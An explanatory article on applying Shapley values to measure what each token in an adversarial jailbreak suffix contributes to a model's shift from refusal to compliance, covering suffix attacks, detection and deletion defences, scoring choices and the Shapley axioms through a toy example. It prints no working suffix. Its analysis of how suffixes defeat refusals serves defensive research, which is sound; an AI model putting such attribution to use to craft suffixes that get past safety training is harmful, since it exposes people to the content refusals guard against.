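# Shapley values for measuring what each token in an adversarial suffix contributes

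## Adversarial suffixes and the problem of dividing credit among tokens

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model processes) that, when appended to a request, changes the model's answer from refusal to compliance. These strings usually look like gibberish, and nobody can tell by looking which parts of one matter. One way to find out is to treat the tokens as members of a team and divide the team's success among them. The Shapley value is a well-known rule for doing this. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. The rule takes some effort to compute, so it helps to see first what goes wrong with the simpler measures most people would try.

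### Tokens, refusals and suffixes

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a number. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. The model then computes which token is likely to come next, given the tokens so far, and builds its answer by repeating that step.

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. This training follows the much longer training that gives a model its general abilities. It does not reliably erase what the model could otherwise produce, so people look for ways around it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a prompt intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's output, including refusals.

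A suffix attack is a jailbreak in which the attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a sequence to the end, which Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, describe as short and unintelligible. Attackers find these sequences by automated search. Because no person chose the tokens for their meaning, we can't work out what a given token is for from what a writer intended.

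Current models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported running the same attacks against four leading models. It broke two of them for under $300 each. For the other two, it found no jailbreak that worked across most harmful requests in a domain, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The attacks combined many techniques, so these figures don't measure the cost of suffix attacks alone. Still, they give little reason to think that the problem has gone away, and the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

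### Why a defender wants to know which tokens matter

A defender would first like to detect a suffix. A list of known suffixes is not enough, because suffixes are free-form text and can take endlessly many forms, as Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrapSuffix*. Early defences instead computed a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model, and blocked prompts that scored too high. But perplexity alone can produce many false alarms, according to work that the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) reviews. People send odd-looking text for many innocent reasons. A suffix differs from such text in its effect on the answer, which a defender can measure token by token.

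Knowing each token's effect would also help defenders remove the suffix. A safety filter is more likely to recognise a harmful request once the suffix is gone. A defence called erase-and-check deletes one block of tokens after another, runs a safety filter on every shortened prompt, and rejects the original if the filter flags any of them. Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025), in *Explain-Delete-Defend*, object that this is too slow for live use, because one prompt can require hundreds of checks. They propose scoring the tokens first and deleting the most influential ones in a single step. But if an essential token gets a score of zero, the defender may well delete the wrong text.

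Another reason is to understand the weakness itself, which can be useful in practice. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how information travels inside a model from the suffix to the last few tokens before the answer begins. Suppressing that flow at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss in the model's usefulness. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach to jailbreaks. It looks for the smallest set of changes to a model's internal states that restores the refusal, then examines which tokens those changes fall on.

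Both of these studies require access to the model's internals, which many defenders lack. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, say that existing defences often cannot be deployed widely because they require the same access. Scoring tokens by deleting them and observing how the answer changes requires only submitting prompts and grading the responses.

Not every defence needs such scores. Du and colleagues alter the model's responses to suffixes so that an attacker's search either fails or ends in a suffix with a traceable fingerprint, and they report an average attack success rate below 0.01%. A developer who can do that may not much care which token did what. But someone who has a working suffix and wants to know why it works still has to find out what each token contributes.

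### A suffix as a team of tokens

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number for every group those players could form. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) shows how to apply this to language models. The players can be the tokens of an input, and each group's number can be any measurable quality of the model's prediction, such as its correctness or confidence.

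Let the set of players N be all the tokens in the adversarial suffix. The user's request is not a player and always stays in the prompt. A coalition S is the subset of suffix tokens we keep, in their original order, when we remove or replace the others. Its value v(S) is the score the model gets when only the tokens in S remain. In the simplest case, v(S) is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. The empty coalition ∅ is the request alone, which the model refuses, so v(∅) = 0.

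The last definition is the one on which everything else rests. The marginal contribution of a token i to a coalition S that does not contain it is the change in score when one adds i:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A token's marginal contribution depends on the coalition it joins. The same token can have a marginal contribution of 1 to one coalition and 0 to another, so a token generally has no single contribution until someone decides how to combine these numbers.

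A suffix of n tokens has 2ⁿ coalitions, and each token has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions. A three-token suffix therefore has eight coalitions and four marginal contributions per token. A suffix of twenty tokens, the length of the longest that Djema and colleagues tested, has 1,048,576 coalitions and 524,288 marginal contributions per token.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a suffix has three tokens, a, b and c. It works when a is present with b, c or both, and fails otherwise. The example is invented, and a real suffix would be longer and its scores less clean, but this is about the smallest case with one token that is always needed and two that can replace each other. All eight coalitions are as follows.

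| Tokens kept (S) | v(S) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | the model refuses the bare request |
| a | 0 | b and c are both missing |
| b | 0 | a is missing |
| c | 0 | a is missing |
| a, b | 1 | a is present with b |
| a, c | 1 | a is present with c |
| b, c | 0 | a is missing |
| a, b, c | 1 | the full suffix works |

This table shows exactly how the suffix's success or failure depends on its tokens. The difficulty is to summarise its eight numbers in three, one for each token, without losing what matters. With twenty tokens, the table has more than a million rows to summarise in twenty numbers.

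### Two obvious measures

The most natural thing to do is to delete one token and see whether the suffix still works. The leave-one-out effect of token i is the drop in v when one removes i from the full suffix:

v(N) − v(N \ {i})

where N \ {i} means all the tokens except i. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use this formula for the parts of a language-model prompt and describe it as a form of counterfactual reasoning: how would the output have differed without this part? It is also cheap. For twenty tokens one needs the score of the full suffix and twenty more, 21 in all.

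One can also go in the opposite direction, starting from the bare request and adding a single token. The effect of token i on its own is

v({i}) − v(∅)

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brings 26 methods for explaining model predictions under one framework. It lists both measures and notes that the second is essentially the reverse of the first.

In the example, removing a leaves b and c, and v({b, c}) = 0, so the leave-one-out effect of a is 1 − 0 = 1. Removing b leaves a and c, and the suffix still works, so the leave-one-out effect of b is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of c. None of the tokens makes the model comply on its own, so all three score 0 when tested alone.

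The leave-one-out scores are right about a. Every coalition that succeeds contains it, so a defender who wants only to break this one suffix can delete a. But the scores are misleading about b and c, which both get 0 even though the attack needs at least one of them. Deleting both leaves a alone, which breaks the suffix just as surely as deleting a. The score of b also depends entirely on whether c is present. If c is removed first, leaving a and b, the leave-one-out effect of b rises from 0 to 1, although b is the same token and the rule by which the suffix works has not changed.

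The second measure fares no better, since it cannot even distinguish this suffix from a string that has no effect at all.

### Where the measures go wrong

The example mixes joint and redundant effects. A joint effect appears only when every token of a group is present. Naudot and colleagues consider a pair in which either member alone scores 0 and the two together score 1. Removing either one destroys the effect, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the total effect is only 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the opposite case, in which two parts of a model play the same critical role and only one of them is necessary. This effect is redundant, meaning that it appears when at least one member of the group is present. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0.

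Measuring each token's effect on its own makes the opposite errors, giving zero credit to both tokens in the joint pair and counting the redundant pair's effect twice.

| Case | Leave-one-out effects | Their sum | Effects alone | Their sum | v(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, both needed | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two tokens, either enough | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Running example (a, b, c) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

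In the two simple cases, the leave-one-out scores do not add up to the suffix's total effect, which could alert a careful analyst to a problem. In the running example, shown in the last row, they add up to exactly 1, so they look like a complete account of the suffix even though they are not.

Redundancy causes the same problem when there are more than two interchangeable parts. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves this for training data, where the players are data points and several can cover the same category. If every category has at least two points, removing any single point loses nothing, so every point in the dataset has a leave-one-out value of zero. Covert and colleagues similarly warn that removing input features one at a time can produce scores near zero for a whole group of correlated features that matters a good deal collectively. Leave-one-out could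 in principle make a suffix with enough redundancy look as if none of its tokens matter.

Removing tokens in pairs as well as individually would work in the running example, since deleting b and c together reveals their role. But three interchangeable tokens would require removing triples, and a defender does not know in advance how large the groups are. Twenty tokens contain 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to test. Even a complete set of these tests would not determine how to turn the results into a score for each token.

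Writing out all four marginal contributions of b shows what is missing. Adding b to the bare request or to c alone changes nothing. Adding it to a and c also changes nothing, because the suffix already works without it. Adding b to a alone turns failure into success. The marginal contributions of b are therefore 0, 0, 0 and 1. The two obvious measures use only the contributions to the empty coalition and to {a, c}, so neither includes the one case in which b matters. Covert and colleagues describe the general defect as putting all of a measure's weight on a single marginal contribution and none on the rest.

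A better score would have to give some weight to that case. Then b and c would each have to receive some of the credit, presumably in equal amounts, since swapping them leaves the table of coalitions unchanged. But an equal three-way split also looks wrong, because a is necessary for every success and neither b nor c is. How should the full suffix's total effect of 1 be divided among a, b and c?

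## Turning a suffix into a game: what is scored and what replaces a missing token

In the example with a, b and c, the eight values of v were given. For a real suffix, an analyst must get them by running a model, after deciding what counts as success and what replaces a missing token in the prompt. Two analysts who decide differently are studying different games, and they can get different Shapley values for the same suffix without either having made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs, that no such method is free of assumptions. For Shapley values, they think the most consequential choice is often the definition of v.

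### What to score

The cheapest score comes from the very start of the reply. Many refusals open in one of a few ways, often with a word like "Sorry", and a model computes a probability for every possible first token before it writes anything. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of a chosen set of refusal tokens at that position and takes the log-odds of the sum P, which is log(P / (1 − P)). For a suffix game one flips the sign, so that v rises as refusal becomes less likely:

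v(S) = log((1 − P(S)) / P(S))

where P(S) is the refusal probability when only the tokens in S remain. A single pass through the model gives this number. The obvious alternative is to sample many replies and count the refusals, which *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) found time-consuming enough to look for a substitute.

The shortcut misses some refusals. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that someone has to write the list of refusal tokens by hand, and a list that fits one model may not fit another. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of one opening, "I can't", in a small Llama model, and reports that this opening covers about 88% of refusals. Its probability averaged 63.1% on harmful requests, whereas a second language model that read replies to a smaller sample of requests counted 74.0% as refusals. With a suffix, a model may also open with an agreeable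 phrase and refuse a sentence later, so v rises even though the attack fails.

First-token scores also require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. A service that reports only the few most likely tokens may leave out the tokens being scored. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for a related score, the log-probability of one particular reply, because that reply can become very improbable when the prompt changes.

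A safety classifier scores the model's full reply rather than just its opening words, and returns a probability that the reply is harmful. Evaluating each coalition therefore requires generating a full reply and running the classifier on it. Ordinary moderation only needs harmful replies to score higher than harmless ones, but Shapley values average differences between scores, so the size of those differences also matters. If the score jumps from 0.02 to 0.98 while the replies change only gradually, whichever token happens to trigger the jump gets nearly all the credit.

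Existing classifiers' scores tend to jump rather than change gradually. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers, all widely used in safety research, tend to be overconfident. It also found that six classifiers had calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of between 12% and 31% when grading replies on adversarial data. More accurate classification has not solved this problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of the paper's own model.

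The score can also be a yes-or-no verdict from a judge, usually another language model, on whether the reply complies. This comes closest to what a defender wants to know. It takes about as much compute as a classifier and ignores near misses, so a token that only brings the model close to complying gets no credit for that.

Judges make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from attack experiments and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. They would probably do better in a suffix game. The human labellers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade and which many coalitions would produce. But the errors still matter because they fall among the flagged replies, which determine when a suffix starts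 to work.

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Changing the judge could presumably also reverse the order of two tokens.

Scoring by similarity to the original reply requires no definition of refusal. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) sets v(S) to the similarity between the model's reply to the kept tokens and its reply to the full prompt. It compares the two replies by their words and gives rare words more weight. Naudot and colleagues instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both versions work through an ordinary chat interface. To test their version, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted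 random words into ordinary prompts. The original words scored higher than the inserted ones by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.017 when the scores were random.

Similarity seems the weakest of the four choices for suffixes. It gives a low score to a coalition that produces an equally harmful answer in different words, and some credit to a refusal that repeats the request's vocabulary. Similarity is a reasonable measure for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, but a defender wants to know why the model answered at all.

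### The same tokens on different scales

The chance of compliance can be measured on different scales, and the choice of scale can create or remove an interaction between tokens. Suppose that the log-odds of compliance are −5 for the bare request, and that two tokens, d and e, each add 3. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). The last column below is 1 when the probability exceeds one half.

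| Tokens kept | Log-odds | Probability | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| d alone, or e alone | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| d and e | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The interaction in the last row is the amount by which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects:

v({d, e}) − v({d}) − v({e}) + v(∅)

In log-odds this is 1 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 0, so the two tokens' effects add without any interaction. In probability it is 0.731 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.007, or about 0.50, which is most of the total rise of 0.724. On the yes-or-no scale the tokens have an effect only together, even though the model is the same in all three columns.

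The interaction also depends on the log-odds of the bare request. Suppose these are −1, as they might be if the model refuses the request only weakly, and d and e again add 3 each. The probability is now 0.269 with neither token, 0.881 with either one and 0.993 with both, so the interaction is about −0.50. Tokens that seemed to depend on each other now look largely redundant. An analyst comparing one suffix across several requests could easily mistake this for a change in how the suffix works.

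The best scale depends on the question. Probability suits questions about risk because it measures how often the attack succeeds. Log-odds are better for testing whether tokens affect the model independently, but they can give great weight to changes that hardly matter. A token that raises the chance of compliance from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the log-odds, more than d and e together, yet the model still refuses almost every time. Anyone who reports a joint effect in probabilities should check whether it remains in log-odds. If it disappears, it came from the nonlinear relationship between the two scales.

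### What takes the place of a missing token

Here x is the full suffix and f(x) is the score the model gets when x follows the request. The obvious way to leave tokens out, used by Horovicz and Goldshmidt, is to delete them and close the gaps. This is possible because language models accept prompts of any length, but it also shifts the tokens that come after. Deleting the first of twenty tokens moves the other nineteen one place forward and puts the second token next to the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that the position of adversarial tokens in a prompt changes their effect, so some of what deletion attributes to the missing token may be due to the shift. If the analyst submits text instead of token IDs, the tokenizer may also split the joined text differently, and the coalition then contains tokens that were never in the suffix.

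A fixed filler keeps every remaining token where it was. One picks a neutral-looking token and puts it in each empty place. This gives the baseline game, in which b stands for a suffix made only of fillers and N \ S for the missing tokens:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_{N \ S})

However, no token is guaranteed to be neutral. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with a product of two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference value for both is 0, each input gets half the credit. If the reference value for the first input is 1 instead, replacing that input changes nothing, and the second gets all the credit. Something similar could happen with a, b and c. If the filler has the same effect as b, then a succeeds on its own, because the filler in b's position already acts as b does, and both b and c appear to contribute nothing to any coalition.

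Averaging over many replacements makes the result depend less on one unlucky filler. In the marginal game, one draws replacements X̃ at random, without regard to the tokens that remain, and averages the scores:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X̃_{N \ S})]

The conditional game draws only replacements that are plausible next to the kept tokens:

v(S) = E[f(X̃) | X̃_S = x_S]

E is the average over the draws, and the vertical bar means "given that". *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) sets out all three games side by side. According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal and conditional games give the same Shapley values when the tokens are statistically independent, and generally give different ones otherwise.

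The usual argument for the conditional game is weaker for adversarial suffixes. The argument is that random replacements produce inputs unlike anything the model normally sees, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide, but the full suffix is already gibberish. It is also unclear what a plausible neighbour for a gibberish token would be. The conditional game can also give one token credit for another's effect. If the first token makes the second predictable, the random draws often restore the second whenever the first is kept.

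Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the conditional approach to a single missing token. They try every token in the vocabulary in its place, weighting each by its probability given the text on both sides. The token's score is the log of the ratio of the reply's probability with the original token to its weighted average probability over the candidates. One missing token requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. If ten are missing and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ combinations, so a full suffix game would have to rely on a sample.

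The choice of scale matters again when averaging over replacements. If one replacement gives a compliance probability of 0.5 and another gives 0.0001, the average probability is about 0.25. Averaging the log-odds instead gives −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. An analyst therefore has to state whether they averaged probabilities or log-odds.

Deletion seems the natural choice for someone who plans to defend a model by deleting tokens, because the defence will produce the same shortened prompts. For understanding how the suffix works, it is probably better to replace each missing token with a filler that keeps the other tokens in position. It would be sensible to try several fillers, because a token that ranks high with one and low with another has not yet been shown to matter.

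### The starting score, and scores that fall

Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the total to divide depends on the score of the empty coalition. In a suffix game, this total should be the change in score from adding the suffix to the request, so the empty coalition has to be the request alone. Naudot and colleagues, who explain whole prompts, start from an empty prompt. Doing that in a suffix game could make a working suffix appear to reduce compliance. A model that receives an empty prompt has nothing to refuse and might get a compliance score of 0.9. If the request with its full suffix scores 0.73, the total to divide is −0.17.

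Deleting missing tokens gives the right starting point, because the empty coalition is then the bare request. With replacements, the empty coalition is the request followed by fillers or random tokens, which may score differently. Comparing the two scores is a quick test of whether the replacements are neutral. If the bare request scores 0.007 and the request with twenty fillers scores 0.10, the fillers alone raised the score by 0.093, and no token's Shapley value includes that rise. The starting score need not be zero. Subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's score leaves the Shapley values unchanged, as Fumagalli and colleagues note, because the constant cancels in every marginal contribution.

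Adding a token can also lower v. The token may push the model back towards refusal or weaken the effect of its neighbours, and its marginal contribution is then negative. With a yes-or-no score, a suffix can first succeed when the third token is added, fail with the fourth and succeed again with the fifth. Those three tokens contribute 1, −1 and 1, which still add up to 1 even though two of them turned failure into success. A Shapley value near zero may therefore belong to a token that does nothing, or to one that helps in some coalitions and hurts in others.

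### When the model's answers vary

So far v(S) has been a single number, but a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next, because chat models usually choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature setting. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request twenty times at various temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels on different runs. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token, 5% to 12% still did, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent grading. The requests had no suffixes, but those that models complied with more often also tended to be less stable, which suggests that v(S) may be noisiest for the coalitions where a suffix begins to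 work.

Naudot and colleagues examined how this randomness affects the axioms, the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The first axiom to fail is efficiency, which guarantees that the scores add up to the total effect. Suppose there are two tokens d and e, with v(∅) = 0, v({e}) = 0 and v({d, e}) = 1 on every run, while d alone succeeds on some runs and fails on others. The Shapley value averages over two orders. Token d contributes v({d}) − v(∅) when it comes first and v({d, e}) − v({e}) when it comes second. Token e contributes v({e}) − v(∅) when it comes first and v({d, e}) − v({d}) when it comes second.

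The score v({d}) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it should cancel from the sum. Suppose instead that the analyst reruns the model each time the score is needed. When computing the value of d, the run with d alone succeeds, and d gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1. When computing the value of e, the run with d alone fails, and e gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The two values add up to 1.5, although the suffix's total effect is 1.

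Two other axioms hold only for observed contributions. Tokens with identical observed contributions get equal values, and a token whose observed contributions are all zero gets zero. With fresh draws, a token that has no effect will often show a few contributions of 1 or −1 by chance.

To fix this, Naudot and colleagues propose caching, which means running each coalition once, storing the result and reusing it wherever that coalition appears. The stored numbers form an ordinary deterministic game, so all the axioms hold again. Caching also reduces the number of model calls. For twenty tokens, exact computation takes about 21 million calls with fresh draws, but only about one million with caching, one for each coalition.

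But the noise in a cached draw still affects the Shapley values. If the one stored run of d alone succeeded, d gets 1 and e gets 0. If it failed, each gets 0.5. Both answers add up to 1 and satisfy every axiom, and a reader can't tell from either that a single random reply decided between them. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes the same situation for players whose data are random: each realisation is a deterministic game with its own Shapley values, so repeated draws give a distribution of values. Naudot and colleagues themselves warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use.

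It is better to run each coalition several times and cache the average. For a yes-or-no score, the average estimates the probability of compliance. When that probability is one half, ten runs give a standard error of about 0.16 and a hundred runs give 0.05. The number of replies grows in proportion to the number of runs, so ten runs of every coalition in a twenty-token suffix would take more than ten million replies. First-token probabilities largely avoid the need for repeated runs because the model computes them before any random choice, which is a strong argument for using them despite their gaps. The noise from random replies is separate from the error that comes from sampling only some of the orders, and adding more orders to a cached game does not remove it.

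Running the model more times makes the average score more precise, but it doesn't correct a score that is wrong on average. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, split each measured score into a true value and an error, and show that the expected Shapley value equals the true one plus the average error in the token's marginal contributions. This bias vanishes when the average error is the same for every coalition. A judge of adversarial replies is unlikely to meet that condition. If it tends to score garbled text as compliance, a token that only garbles the reply will get a positive Shapley value.

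## The Shapley value and the axioms that single it out

An analyst who has a reliable score for every coalition still has to turn those scores into one number per token. In the example with a, b and c, the analyst must divide a total effect of 1 among one token that is necessary for every success and two that can replace each other. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the general problem in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). He set down a few conditions, or axioms, that a division should satisfy and proved that exactly one rule satisfies them all.

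### Averaging over orders

Suppose we start with the bare request and add the suffix tokens one at a time until the suffix is complete. Each token makes its marginal contribution when it arrives. A different order generally gives different contributions, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

φ_i(v) = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φ_i(v) is the Shapley value of token i, n is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all n! orders π, and P is the set of tokens that come before i in π. Each π is an order in which tokens join the coalition and doesn't affect their positions in the prompt, so the coalition {a, c} produces the same prompt whether a or c joins first.

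Three tokens have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Contribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In every order, exactly one token, called the pivotal token, turns failure into success. Token a is pivotal whenever it comes second or third, because b or c is then already present. Token b is pivotal only when a comes first and b second, and c only when a comes first and c second. Tokens b and c therefore get some credit, which they did not under leave-one-out, but much less than a.

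### Averaging over coalitions

A twenty-token suffix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but most of the terms in the formula are repeats. What a token contributes depends on which tokens arrived before it, and their order among themselves makes no difference. We can therefore group the orders by the coalition S that precedes token i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S, where |S| is their number, and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the tokens that come after i. Sarpong and Commey use this count to show that the average over orders equals a weighted sum over coalitions:

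φ_i(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N \ {i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With three tokens, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The marginal contributions of b to ∅, {a}, {c} and {a, c} are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so its value is again 1/6.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, write the same weight as 1 divided by the product of n and the number of coalitions of that size, so each size from 0 to n − 1 gets a total weight of 1/n. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Random here means drawing the size first, with all sizes equally likely, and then a coalition of that size.

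In a suffix of twenty tokens, a token's leave-one-out effect and its effect on its own thus each get a weight of 1/20. The remaining 90% of the weight goes to coalitions that neither measure uses.

### The four axioms

The axioms are easiest to state when v(∅) = 0. If the bare request has a nonzero score, we first subtract it from every coalition's score.

**Efficiency.** The values of all the tokens add up to v(N). For a suffix, v(N) is the total rise in score from the bare request to the request with the full suffix.

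To prove that the Shapley value is efficient, take a single order t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and add up the contributions:

[v({t₁}) − v(∅)] + [v({t₁, t₂}) − v({t₁})] + … + [v(N) − v(N \ {tₙ})]

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals v(N) − v(∅). Every order gives this same total, so the average does too.

The argument works for any scores, not just 0 and 1. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a game in which three players score 7, 11 and 14 alone and 25 together. The first player adds 7 in four of the six orders and 2 in the two where it arrives last. The three players' contributions add up to 25 in every order, and so do their Shapley values, which are 32/6, 50/6 and 68/6.

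**Symmetry.** If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get equal values. In the running example, this applies to b and c. Only a token's effect on v matters, so a punctuation mark and a word fragment can be symmetric.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, object that players are not always interchangeable in this way. When one training example is a copy of another, for instance, it may make sense to consider only orders in which the original comes first. Someone could make a similar case for suffixes, since a model processes text from left to right. But if we allow only the order a, b, c, then b gets all the credit. Token c gets nothing because b comes before it, and a gets nothing even though no coalition succeeds without it. This might show where the model stops refusing as the text grows longer, but it is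 a poor measure of what each token contributes.

Under the **null player** axiom, a token has a value of 0 if adding it never changes the score, whichever other tokens are present. This keeps a defender from investigating tokens that have no effect.

Shapley originally combined this axiom with efficiency into a single axiom. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, the combined axiom requires that if every coalition's score depends only on which members of a group T it contains, the values within T add up to v(T). If T is the whole suffix, this gives efficiency. If T is every token except a null one, the values within T add up to v(N), leaving 0 for the null token.

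**Additivity.** If v and w are two games with the same tokens, then φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w). The two games could come from appending the same suffix to two different requests. An analyst who tests a suffix on a hundred requests gets the same result by averaging the scores and computing one set of Shapley values as by computing a set for each request and averaging those. Rozemberczki and colleagues interpret the axiom similarly for a classifier evaluated on two datasets.

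The average over orders also satisfies the last three axioms. If i and j are symmetric, swapping them in every order matches each contribution of i with an equal contribution of j. A null token contributes 0 in every order. Every marginal contribution in v + w is the sum of the corresponding contributions in v and w.

### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The uniqueness proof breaks a game into simple games in which the axioms fully determine each token's value. For any group of tokens T, let u_T be the game that scores 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. The tokens in T have an effect only together, and the other tokens have none.

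Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these simple games:

v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S, T ≠ ∅} c_T

The weight c_T is the dividend of T, the part of v that belongs to T and to none of its subsets. One finds the dividends by working up from small groups to large ones. A single token's dividend is its score alone. The dividend of a pair is the pair's score minus the two single dividends. In general,

c_T = v(T) − Σ_{R ⊂ T, R ≠ ∅} c_R

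where R runs over the smaller groups inside T. Each step fixes one dividend, so there is always exactly one way to write the game as such a sum.

In the running example, no token succeeds alone, so each single token has a dividend of 0. The pairs ab and ac each have a dividend of 1, and bc has a dividend of 0. The dividend for all three tokens together is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It is negative because the dividends of ab and ac add up to 2, but the score with all three tokens present is only 1.

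The axioms determine every token's value in each of the simple games, multiplied by its dividend c_T. The tokens outside T are null players, so they get 0. Those inside T are symmetric, so they get equal values. By efficiency, these values add up to c_T, so each token in T gets c_T/|T|.

Additivity then requires us to add up these shares over all the groups:

φ_i(v) = Σ_{T containing i} c_T / |T|

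The axioms therefore determine every token's value in every game, so at most one rule can satisfy them. The average over orders satisfies them, so it is that rule. A token's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends of the groups that contain it, each divided by the number of tokens in the group.

| Group | Dividend | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
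| a, c | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a, b, c | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The equal split also follows from the arrival orders. When a group has a joint effect, the last member to arrive completes the group and gets the group's whole dividend, and each member is equally likely to be last.

A suffix of twenty tokens has 1,048,575 dividends but only twenty Shapley values, so very different suffixes can have the same values. Suppose a adds 2/3 to the probability of compliance, and b and c add 1/6 each, regardless of which other tokens are present. The Shapley values are the same as in the running example, although these tokens do not interact.

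### The Banzhaf value

A simpler rule gives every coalition the same weight. The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed as a measure of voting power, is the plain average of a token's marginal contributions:

β_i(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_{S ⊆ N \ {i}} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In the running example, a makes a difference to three of the four coalitions it can join, and b and c to one of four each. Their Banzhaf values are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. These add up to 5/4 instead of 1, so the Banzhaf value is not efficient, although it satisfies the other three axioms. Rescaling the values to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 makes them add up to 1, but such rescaling generally breaks additivity.

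The Banzhaf value of token i is the difference between the average score with the token and the average score without it when a defender keeps or drops each of the other tokens by tossing a coin. That could be the right measure for someone designing a defence that deletes tokens at random.

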